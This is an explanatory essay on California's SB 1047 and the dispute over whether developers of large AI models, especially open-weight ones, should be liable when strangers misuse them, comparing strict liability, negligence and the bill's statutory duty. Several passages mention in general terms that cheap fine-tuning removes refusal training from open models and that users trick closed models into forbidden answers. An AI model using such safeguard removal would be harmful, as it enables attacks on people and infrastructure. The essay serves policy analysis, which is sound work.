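# Why open-source developers and venture investors opposed holding AI developers liable for user misuse

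## What liability was proposed, and who objected

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have made the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models, meaning the organisations that trained them, liable to the state in some cases when other people used those models to cause a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the argument was about whether a developer should have to pay if a stranger uses its model to commit a crime. Several well-known researchers, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and organisations that publish open-source software opposed the bill, and some of them predicted that it would end the free release of powerful models.

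### Weights, fine-tuning and derivative models

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, and the developer cannot take them back after release. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was by far the most powerful open-weight model up to that point.

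Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it can require very little data. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to OpenAI's own guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount.

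Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but Understanding AI cited research in which fine-tuning easily removed such refusals. A copy or altered version of a developer's model is a derivative model, even if someone else made it, so the liability question for open-weight models is largely about derivatives.

### One attack under three liability rules

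Suppose a developer spends a little over $100 million on computing to train a new model and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to attack California's electricity grid, causing $500 million of damage. The stranger has no money, so the victims seek compensation from the developer.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. Under a strict rule for misuse, the developer would owe the full $500 million once the victims showed that the model had contributed to the attack, even if the developer had carefully tested the model for months.

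Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. California already has a general rule of this kind in section 1714(a) of its Civil Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill summarised that rule as making people responsible for injuries that their lack of ordinary care causes to others. The victims would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused their loss. A developer that had tested the model for hacking ability and found little might well win, while one that had skipped the tests could owe up to the full loss. The stranger's crime is a further obstacle for the victims, because courts often treat someone else's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable.

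SB 1047 instead proposed a statutory duty of care that the state would enforce. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to write a safety protocol, test the model for dangerous abilities, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down the copies it controlled (opponents' letters called this a "kill switch"). It also had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The developer in the example would owe nothing under the bill if it had done all this. Otherwise, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing, which is about $10 million here, or 2% of the damage. For a later violation, the maximum rose to 30% of the computing cost, about $30 million. The Attorney General could also recover monetary and punitive damages, and could ask a court for an injunction against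 a developer that had skipped its precautions, even if no attack had occurred.

No version of SB 1047 made developers strictly liable for misuse, although opponents often wrote as if one did. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, objected to liability "automatically defaulting to the developer", which describes strict liability. One clause of the final text came closest to this. It forbade a developer to release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, and did not mention how carefully the developer had looked for that risk. A court would probably have read the clause together with the bill's guidance on reasonable care, but a cautious lawyer could not have been sure of it.

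### How the bill changed between May and August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024, so an objection that was sound in May could be out of date by September. In the later texts, a covered model is one large and costly enough to fall under the bill, and critical harm means mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from listed causes, or harm of similar gravity. The May wording below is partly reconstructed from the California Legislature's 5 June text, which prints the deleted words beside the new ones.

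| | Senate text, passed 21 May | Texts of June and July | Final text, passed 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations in training, or enough computing to match the 2024 performance of such a model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | The same |
| Fine-tuned copies | All remain derivatives of the original model | At first, fine-tuning with over 25% of the original computing ends derivative status; later, 3 × 10^25 operations makes a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million makes a new covered model |
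| Critical harm | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by an autonomous model; comparable harms | Mass casualties added to the last two causes | For cyberattacks, the model must carry out the attack or give precise instructions |
| Standard | Exemption for developers able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability; "reasonable assurance" from the rest | "Reasonable assurance"; exemption abolished in late June | "Reasonable care" |
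| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The Division, moved under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board |
| Who could sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| When | Civil penalties without proof of harm | Civil penalties without proof of harm | Civil penalties only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or on an imminent threat to public safety; injunctions without harm |
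| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | The same |
| Outcome | Senate vote of 32 to 1 | Amended in Assembly committees | Newsom's veto, 29 September 2024: the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether their use was high-risk |

The thresholds were high for the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June that the most advanced models had taken about a tenth of the computing needed to qualify, and Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The May text would have covered cheaper models as software improved, because it also counted any model that performed as well as a very large 2024 model. Wiener removed that clause in June and added the $100 million floor, which no regulator could lower.

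The original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned until the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning ("It is not clear that this is possible"). Its remedy was to let the regulator revise the figure from 2027.

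The $10 million floor was added in August in response to Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. At first it would have made little difference. Lee put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million, already well above the floor. The final definition of a derivative covers small fine-tunes only if they cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, leaves out the cheap alteration in the example above. This looks like a drafting slip. The developer's protocol for the original model still had to deal with later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards.

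CalChamber rightly objected that a developer had to claim the exemption before training, when there was no model to test, and called this a "catch-22". The committee also found the arrangement confusing and removed the exemption.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered because it shifted the standard from a result to the developer's conduct. Under the assurance standard, a developer needed grounds for saying that its model and the derivatives posed no unreasonable risk. Courts have applied the reasonable care standard for generations. The final text required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

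The perjury clause caused the most alarm, though that alarm had the least legal basis. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie, not just a wrong prediction. Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted this definition of perjury but argued that officers would have to swear to estimates that were too imprecise for a sworn statement. According to Tech Policy Press, the August amendments replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones.

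### Whether the bill added liability

In a letter of 1 July, Senator Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, whatever the model's size (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". Under the bill, he wrote, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer failed to evaluate the model or take precautions and a catastrophe then occurred.

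Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He argued that existing liability is limited because a contract between developer and user governs most software use. He relied on the economic-loss rule, under which a party to a contract who has lost only money, with no injury or property damage, must generally seek a remedy under the contract and cannot sue in negligence. The bill would add protocols, annual reviews, auditors and large penalties to that limited exposure. Ramaswamy also noted that even strict liability for defective products begins only when a company sells or distributes something, whereas SB 1047 imposed duties before training started.

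Wiener was right that tort suits were already possible and that the bill gave no private person a new right to sue, but wrong that liability under it required a catastrophe. The June text set no harm condition on civil penalties, and according to Tech Policy Press, the August amendments reduced the Attorney General's power to seek them before harm occurred. Even under the final text, a single injury or an imminent threat to public safety would have been enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his generally careful *Guide to SB 1047*, also described fines more narrowly than the wording does, as following only from critical harms. The bill's narrower liability would have added to the broader tort liability, because Section 22608 left every existing duty and remedy in place. The new duties might also have strengthened private suits, since California's Evidence Code lets a plaintiff who was injured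 by a breach of a safety statute use the breach to raise a presumption of negligence.

The contract argument works well against a developer's customers but is weak in the cases the bill was written for. The owners of a wrecked grid never accepted the developer's terms of use, and damage to their equipment is not pure economic loss. The firm could have made a better argument, that California also restricts negligence claims by strangers who have lost only income. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. Much of the cost of a $500 million cyberattack could be lost income of that sort, so existing liability may be much smaller than Wiener implied. The bill's final text also voided any contract term by which a developer tried to waive liability under the bill or pass it to users, which ruled out the way of avoiding liability that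 Ramaswamy had described.

The bill did add liability. For a developer careful enough to win a negligence case, it would have meant mostly compliance work, plus the risk that the Attorney General would disagree about what level of care was required.

### The objectors and the texts they addressed

The best-known opponents all made their main statements before the amendments of 19 and 22 August. They were objecting to a bill that had a perjury clause and a Frontier Model Division and did not yet use "reasonable care" as its general standard.

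- CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, attacked the perjury clause and the penalties on 3 April (CalChamber (2024)), when the text of 20 March was in force.
- Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted against the bill in June, on the early summer text, arguing that the law should regulate applications and leave the technology alone.
- A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*), read the exemption in June as a demand for guarantees against misuse, shortly before the committee abolished it.
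- Y Combinator sent its opposition letter in June, also on the early summer text.
- Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, said at Y Combinator on 25 July that he would struggle to know how to comply with the text of 3 July.
- Andreessen Horowitz followed an open letter of June, which Fortune (2024) reported, with its legal letter of 2 August on the text of 3 July. Its partner Martin Casado was "a particularly forceful voice" among the investors opposed, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*.
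- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published an essay in early August on the text of 3 July.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, wrote jointly in early August on the same text.
- Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected in August, in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, that the original developer would be liable for misuse downstream. She too was addressing the text of 3 July.

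## The argument for regulating applications instead of models

Andrew Ng made the most general argument against SB 1047, that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI and not the models themselves.

1. A model is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the electric motor.
2. Whether it is safe depends on its application, meaning the particular product or purpose that someone builds with it.
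3. Its maker cannot foresee every use or prevent all the harmful ones.
4. Legal duties and liability therefore belong with applications, and nobody should owe anything merely for having made the model.

If the argument is sound, it rules out liability for negligence as well as strict liability, so even a careless developer would owe nothing when a stranger misused its model.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

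In his 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng objected to a White House executive order that measured a model's risk by the amount of computing behind it. He compared models to motors, writing that a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender and a 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car. The larger motor can do more damage, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. Ng argued that it therefore makes sense to regulate the devices and weapons rather than regulate motors by horsepower.

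He wanted a fair amount of regulation for applications. He thought medical devices and self-driving cars should be safe, lending software should not discriminate, and the rules should tighten as a product reaches more people. He also favoured compulsory transparency for any company that delivers content to a large audience. He classed a model in a data centre that end-users could not reach as technology, and software built from it for a particular purpose as an application. A company whose chatbot serves 100 million people has the kind of reach he thought called for more oversight, so his exemption for technology matters most to a developer that publishes weights and builds no product on them.

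In June 2024 Ng published *Blenders Versus Bombs* in The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI. It describes a hypothetical law that makes motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone uses a motor harmfully. Manufacturers would either shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but the public would lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. Ng thought SB 1047 would have the same effect on AI, because no developer could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause $500 million of damage.

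Ng was arguing against strict liability for misuse, which SB 1047 never imposed. In June he objected that the bill demanded assurances no developer could give, and the test for an exemption at that time gave him some basis for saying so. He repeated the objection on 29 August in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), adding that a computer maker cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its product to hack a bank, nor a pencil maker that nobody will write illegal speech. By then the bill required reasonable care, which a developer can take without guaranteeing anything. Ng acknowledged that removing the perjury clause and adding dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad", but he did not discuss the new standard of care.

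### Whether safety belongs to the application

Ng credited the claim that safety is a property of applications to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their central point in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email may consist of a reminder that a project deadline is close and a link to the details. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is likewise ordinary synthetic biology. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse must sit outside the model, as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already do.

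Ng's version is more absolute than theirs. They allowed "a few exceptions", including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their view of responsibility was also very different. Developers profit from the good uses of their models, they wrote, and so should morally bear some of the cost of the bad ones, although the law had no tool to enforce this. They admitted that nobody yet understood well how to allocate liability for misuse. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They cited the principle of the least-cost avoider, which puts the burden on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, sometimes the developer.

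Even if safety depends on context, a further argument is needed to show that the maker owes nothing, and Ng did not take one from this essay. A person who hands car keys to a drunk friend may be negligent, even though the keys are harmless in themselves. In a direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the surrounding system or the setting in which it is used, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

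### How far a model resembles a motor

Unlike a motor, which turns whatever someone attaches to it, a model can refuse requests if its developer trains it to. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, discusses developers' control over model behaviour in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and write principles of behaviour that help generate its training data. This gives them substantial but imperfect control over, for example, how freely a model discusses safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine.

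Ng answered that users regularly trick even closed models into giving forbidden answers, and that fine-tuning can remove the refusals from open ones. Refusals do fail against skilled and determined people, but they may still stop the less skilled, and a duty of reasonable care does not require a perfect safeguard. A developer that hosts its model can also review an account's whole history and suspend the user, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered far easier than judging each request as it arrives. A developer that publishes weights gives up that ability, but it still decides what to train and whether to release it. The comparison with a motor therefore fits best for an open-weight model after release.

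The comparison is weaker for a model with a rare and dangerous ability. A bomb-maker who cannot buy one brand of small motor will buy another, because almost any of them will run a laboratory machine. A model that can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid may supply the one thing the attacker lacked. Ng's horsepower example is a fair criticism of using size as a stand-in for danger, but SB 1047 used size and cost mainly to decide which developers had to test their models for dangerous abilities. Ng also said that beneficial uses far outnumber harmful ones, but the harm from a single attack could outweigh the benefit of a great many useful emails.

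In 2023 Ng doubted that such abilities would matter soon. Biologists had mostly told him that making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI, because so much of the work happens in the laboratory. In computer security, he expected defenders to benefit most, since they can fix the flaws AI finds. These were empirical judgements, and the one about security quickly became dated. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

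### Offenders with no regulated product

Rules for applications work best when an identifiable business sells or operates something, as in Ng's examples of medical devices, lending software and cars. A stranger who attacks California's grid sells no product and holds no licence. The attack is already a crime, and if the threat of prison has not deterred the attacker, a rule about AI applications is unlikely to. A rule for AI in critical infrastructure would bind the company that runs the grid, not the attacker, though it could make the grid harder to attack.

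In TIME, Ng praised two rules that regulate applications: a Senate bill that would let victims of non-consensual sexual deepfakes sue, and a federal measure against fake product reviews. Both are sensible, but a right to sue does little to help a victim who cannot find the offender, or if the offender has no money.

Ng's argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. The state can leave motors unregulated because it controls the explosives and munitions needed for guided bombs. It has similar points of control over biological weapons, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. A cyberattack may need little more than a capable model and an ordinary computer, in which case regulators have almost nothing to control at the application level until the harm has begun.

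The generality of models, which Ng took as a reason not to regulate them, can also be an argument against sector rules. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the same system may both help discover drugs and hack autonomously. He thought it would be hard to handle such systems through liability "in a sector-specific way", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said liability was a little outside his expertise and did not think it would solve the larger dangers that concerned him.

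Defences outside the model are the best answer for Ng's side. Email filters work no matter who wrote the email, and a well-defended grid can withstand attackers whichever model they use, if any. But Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". If banks and grid operators pay the whole cost, a developer has little financial reason to take even a cheap precaution.

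### Allies with different conclusions

In July 2021, three years before SB 1047, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI executive, told the news agency AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. He was responding to draft European rules on AI. The general principle, as he stated it, does not cover who should pay when a criminal misuses a model.

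In April 2024, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, applied the principle to the release of models, in an argument that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison (2024)). Howard wrote that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody will do harm with it, just as the developer of a web browser or calculator cannot. Ng expected liable motor makers to close or make smaller motors, but Howard expected the biggest firms to survive because they can afford legal teams. He was writing before the $100 million floor, which limited the bill's direct duties to developers with a great deal of money. Smaller firms might still suffer if those developers stopped publishing models.

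Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August 2024. They used an analogy much like Ng's, arguing that the developer of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will write a ransom note with it (Mozilla, 2024). They added that a general-purpose tool able to control its users' actions would seriously harm rights such as privacy, a concern absent from Ng's motor analogy.

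The three organisations nevertheless accepted that safety is "a shared responsibility". They wanted each party's duties to match its ability to cause or reduce harm and to take account of what is technically feasible. Under that principle, which is closer to negligence than to Ng's position, a developer could bear some liability for misuse it had the means to prevent.

The ransom note example is a reason not to hold anyone liable for a general ability to write, but it doesn't apply to a model that can attack a grid unaided. The letter objected mainly to the "reasonable assurance" standard, which the July text defined partly as not meaning full or practical certainty. The August amendments addressed much of the letter's criticism by removing both that standard and the Frontier Model Division, whose wide discretion over thresholds the letter had also criticised. Mozilla still objected at the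 end of August, after the bill had passed.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan agrees with Ng that models are a general-purpose technology and that strict liability for misuse would be a mistake. In his first example, a model that teaches programming exceptionally well teaches a beginner enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the money. In another, a criminal uses a model that sends emails very efficiently to spread malicious software to many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, and he thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

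He then imagines a developer that supplies a university with a copy of its model's weights. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but he thinks the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. If the developer had to pay anyway, it might stop supplying models for valuable work whose benefits go mostly to other people.

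Courts have faced a similar problem with component parts, and their answer favours Ng's motor maker. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for dangerous asbestos parts made by other companies and used with their equipment. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might be used with its own. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is arguably greater for AI, because a general model can be misused in a vast number of ways, whereas the developer of a narrow medical model can anticipate most of its misuses.

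Yet Ramakrishnan also rejects the idea that developers should have no liability at all for foreseeably enabling misuse. He writes that some people in the industry seem to hold this view, and cites a post by Ng of 6 June 2024 that confined liability to specific applications. He calls the position "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Because he leaves the proper extent of liability for another occasion, he offers little direct argument for this judgment, and most of its support has to come from his account of how negligence works.

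American judges often decide whether someone took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose that testing and safeguards costing $2 million would have lowered the chance of a $500 million grid attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), so a developer that skipped the testing and safeguards looks careless. Offering the coding tutor that the thief used looks reasonable, because the only sure precaution would have been to stop teaching programming, which would have hurt all the honest pupils. In the university's case, the developer gave the weights to a known institution that was better placed to test its own changes.

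Negligence can also account for differences of degree. Some scholars would reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. The important difference between them is how much risk each creates. Under negligence, the developer of a more dangerous model must take more care and have a stronger reason to release it. A developer might have such a reason if, for example, hacking tools are already common and publishing a good one would help defenders more than attackers, but that reason would not count under strict liability.

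Judges can also dismiss a whole class of claims early by ruling that the defendant had no duty of care. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though it is foreseeable that some unlicensed buyers will cause accidents. A similar ruling could end the case about the coding tutor before it reached a jury. Ramakrishnan concedes that even negligence liability could deter useful releases, because lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes. He suggests that judges may need to screen these claims with particular care.

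Ng could fairly reply that his rule already covers a company that carelessly runs a chatbot, because a chatbot is an application. But the rule does not cover a developer that finds in its own tests that a model can attack a power grid, publishes the weights with no further precautions, and builds no product. Step four of his argument would protect that developer as fully as one that had tested for months and found nothing dangerous. This is the strongest reason to accept Ramakrishnan's verdict.

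Ramakrishnan thinks liability is not enough, because fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed a similar incentive in 2024. A developer that discovers its model can be used for hacking, and cannot prevent it, must either release the model knowing this or hold it back. They wanted outsiders to lead the testing. Ramakrishnan calls for government or independent experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks, which is the kind of regulation Ng opposes.

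### Restatements in 2026

Ng repeated his principle in The Batch in March 2026. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he supported limits on applications that harm people and endorsed a White House proposal to override state laws that restrict AI development. In May, the computer scientist Ion Stoica made a similar argument in Fortune (2026), objecting that a plan to test models before release "focuses on the wrong target".

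Around the start of June, Ng conceded more than he had during the fight over SB 1047. He wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model had greatly improved the automatic discovery of software flaws. He still expected defenders to benefit in the end, but he accepted that until then attackers could exploit flaws that defenders had not had the resources to find and fix, and he called this "a legitimate risk". He had raised a similar concern in his earlier Senate statement, which described a hostile state using advanced AI against a regional bank with weaker defences.

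He also accepted a new executive order that invited leading developers to share their models with the government voluntarily, though he called it "a close call". The order covers models regardless of what anyone later builds with them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is a property of applications. His position on liability changed very little, and he still objected to "unreasonable types of liability on model trainers if others misuse their models". The word "unreasonable" allows for a reasonable type, but he did not describe one.

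Mozilla and Hugging Face both signed an open letter of 24 July 2026 defending open-weight models, according to Noqta's *Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta Sign Open-Weights Letter as Washington Weighs Restrictions* (2026). The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026). That request is consistent with the proportionate responsibility that Mozilla and Hugging Face had accepted in 2024, but it leaves open what a developer should owe after a stranger misuses its model. Slater complained that safety proposals too often assume a single company controls distribution and can govern everything downstream,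 control that a developer gives up when it publishes its weights.

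## Would liability end the release of open weights?

Predictions that SB 1047 would end open releases rested mostly on the following reasoning. A developer can't recall published weights or stop strangers from removing their safeguards, so if it is liable for misuse of the copies, it carries a risk it no longer controls. It usually gives the weights away, so it earns little from the release to offset that risk. Its lawyers, faced with an untested statute and a possible claim for hundreds of millions of dollars, would tell it to keep the weights private.

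Yann LeCun made the broadest prediction, posting on 12 July 2024 that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers would naturally respond by ending open releases. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta and IBM, argued that companies have little or no control over a model once someone downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Opponents feared that Meta would close its models and leave startups with nothing to build on.

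Taken literally, LeCun's prediction was wrong. The bill put no duties on the makers of cheaper models, and no open-weight model in July 2024 was large enough to be covered. The prediction is more plausible as a claim about the largest future models.

### The narrower case about Meta

Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that liability could end the release of open weights. Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with less than half the computing needed to be covered, but its successor might well exceed that threshold. Meta would then have had to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as the original model. Lee thought the only sure way to comply might be not to release the weights.

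Lee was also unsure whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to its benefits. He could not tell whether a court would call the risk reasonable if attackers used a model for one very expensive cyberattack while defenders used it far more often to find and repair flaws. He expected a company's lawyers to assume the court would not.

Lee saw two ways his prediction could fail. If developers learned to train excellent models for less than $100 million, the bill would never apply to those models. If training costs rose to many billions of dollars, nobody could afford to give weights away, regardless of the law. He worried about costs between those two levels, where the strongest models would be closed and the open ones much weaker.

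The August change to "reasonable care" only partly addressed this problem, because courts applying that standard can normally weigh the benefits of an activity. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly criticised the bill's opponents, still accepted that the bill would make open release harder wherever a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restriction. It noted that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. But ordinary negligence law may already create the same legal risk, and the bill's effect is only what it adds to that risk.

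Some supporters of SB 1047 accepted Lee's prediction and welcomed it. Zvi Mowshowitz told him that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee found this persuasive for models that might threaten human survival, but much less so for ordinary risks. He compared blocking a release over ordinary risks to banning trucks because a few people turn them into bombs.

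### Fei-Fei Li's four claims

Li (2024) gave the best-known version of the open-source objection in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, which Fortune published on 6 August.

She first claimed that the bill held both the culprit and the original developer liable for misuse, and that no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use. This overstated the bill's reach. A developer was liable only if it had broken one of its duties, which did not include predicting every use. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million of computing to train, which budding coders could not afford. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, replied in an open letter that the bill required "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of catastrophes.

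Li also claimed that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on something that might be deleted. Whether this is true depends on what the shutdown clause covered.

Li's third claim was that the bill would cripple academic research. Marcus answered that universities fell below the cost threshold, as Li had acknowledged. Her better argument was that the bill would harm research indirectly, because students and researchers study open-weight models trained by richer organisations and would suffer if those organisations stopped publishing them. Marcus did not address this in his reply, but the argument depends on the prediction that releases would stop.

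Finally, Li objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and that its arbitrary threshold would also cover universities if governments funded them properly. Senator Wiener answered the first point well in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Lofgren, by listing nine other Californian bills on subjects such as deepfakes, election material and discriminatory automated decisions. Li's point about universities is stronger. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman (2024), for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers might also train covered models. These groups would have the same duties as a large company but not the revenue to meet them.

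Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported the bill, replied to Li on 15 August in the Fortune article *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Wiener's office had helped to arrange the article, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company, so neither writer was fully independent. Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it good in every circumstance. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model after its release.

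Bengio wrote that compliance would be more than a "trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to set the acceptable level of risk for everyone. He and Li therefore agreed that the bill might hold back some powerful open models, but disagreed about whether that was a defect.

### What the shutdown clause covered

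The 5 June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and its copies on computers held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It made an exception for models obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence, which would describe most open releases. CalChamber complained that the exception was hard to interpret.

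In late June the committee replaced this with three things a developer had to be able to stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Only the last item mentioned control. Wiener wrote on 1 July, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the amendment made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that the duty continued after that point, because the second item covered every covered model, whoever controlled it. Li assumed the same reading in an article four days later.

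Wiener's reading was the stronger one, though the wording was less clear than he claimed. The same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a model on a stranger's computer fell under the third item, which was limited to copies the developer controlled. That limit would have been pointless for unmodified copies if the second item covered every copy anywhere. The committee also wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy". But an amendment meant to remove one doubt had created another, and Brookings judged Li's claim ambiguous for that reason. The California Legislature settled the matter in the final text by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer", so the objection was wrong from then on.

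Andreessen Horowitz also objected that the clause would force developers to build a shutdown switch into every model, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. This objection is weak, since coverage depended on computing power and cost, which developers budget for in advance. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit the switch. The committee had largely addressed this concern by letting developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs the model, rather than in the model itself.

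### An invented example

The shutdown clause was ultimately a side issue. Liability could discourage releases even without it, and a calculation with invented figures shows when. In this example, a release would earn its developer $3 million and bring other people $200 million in benefits. It would also have a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm through misuse, an expected loss of $5 million. For simplicity, the example holds the risk at 1%, though real precautions would lower it.

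| Rule | Developer's expected result, $ million | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 3 | Yes |
| Strict liability | 3 − 5 = −2 | No |
| Negligence, with $1 million spent on care and accurate courts | 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Negligence, where courts wrongly find fault half the time | 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 | No |
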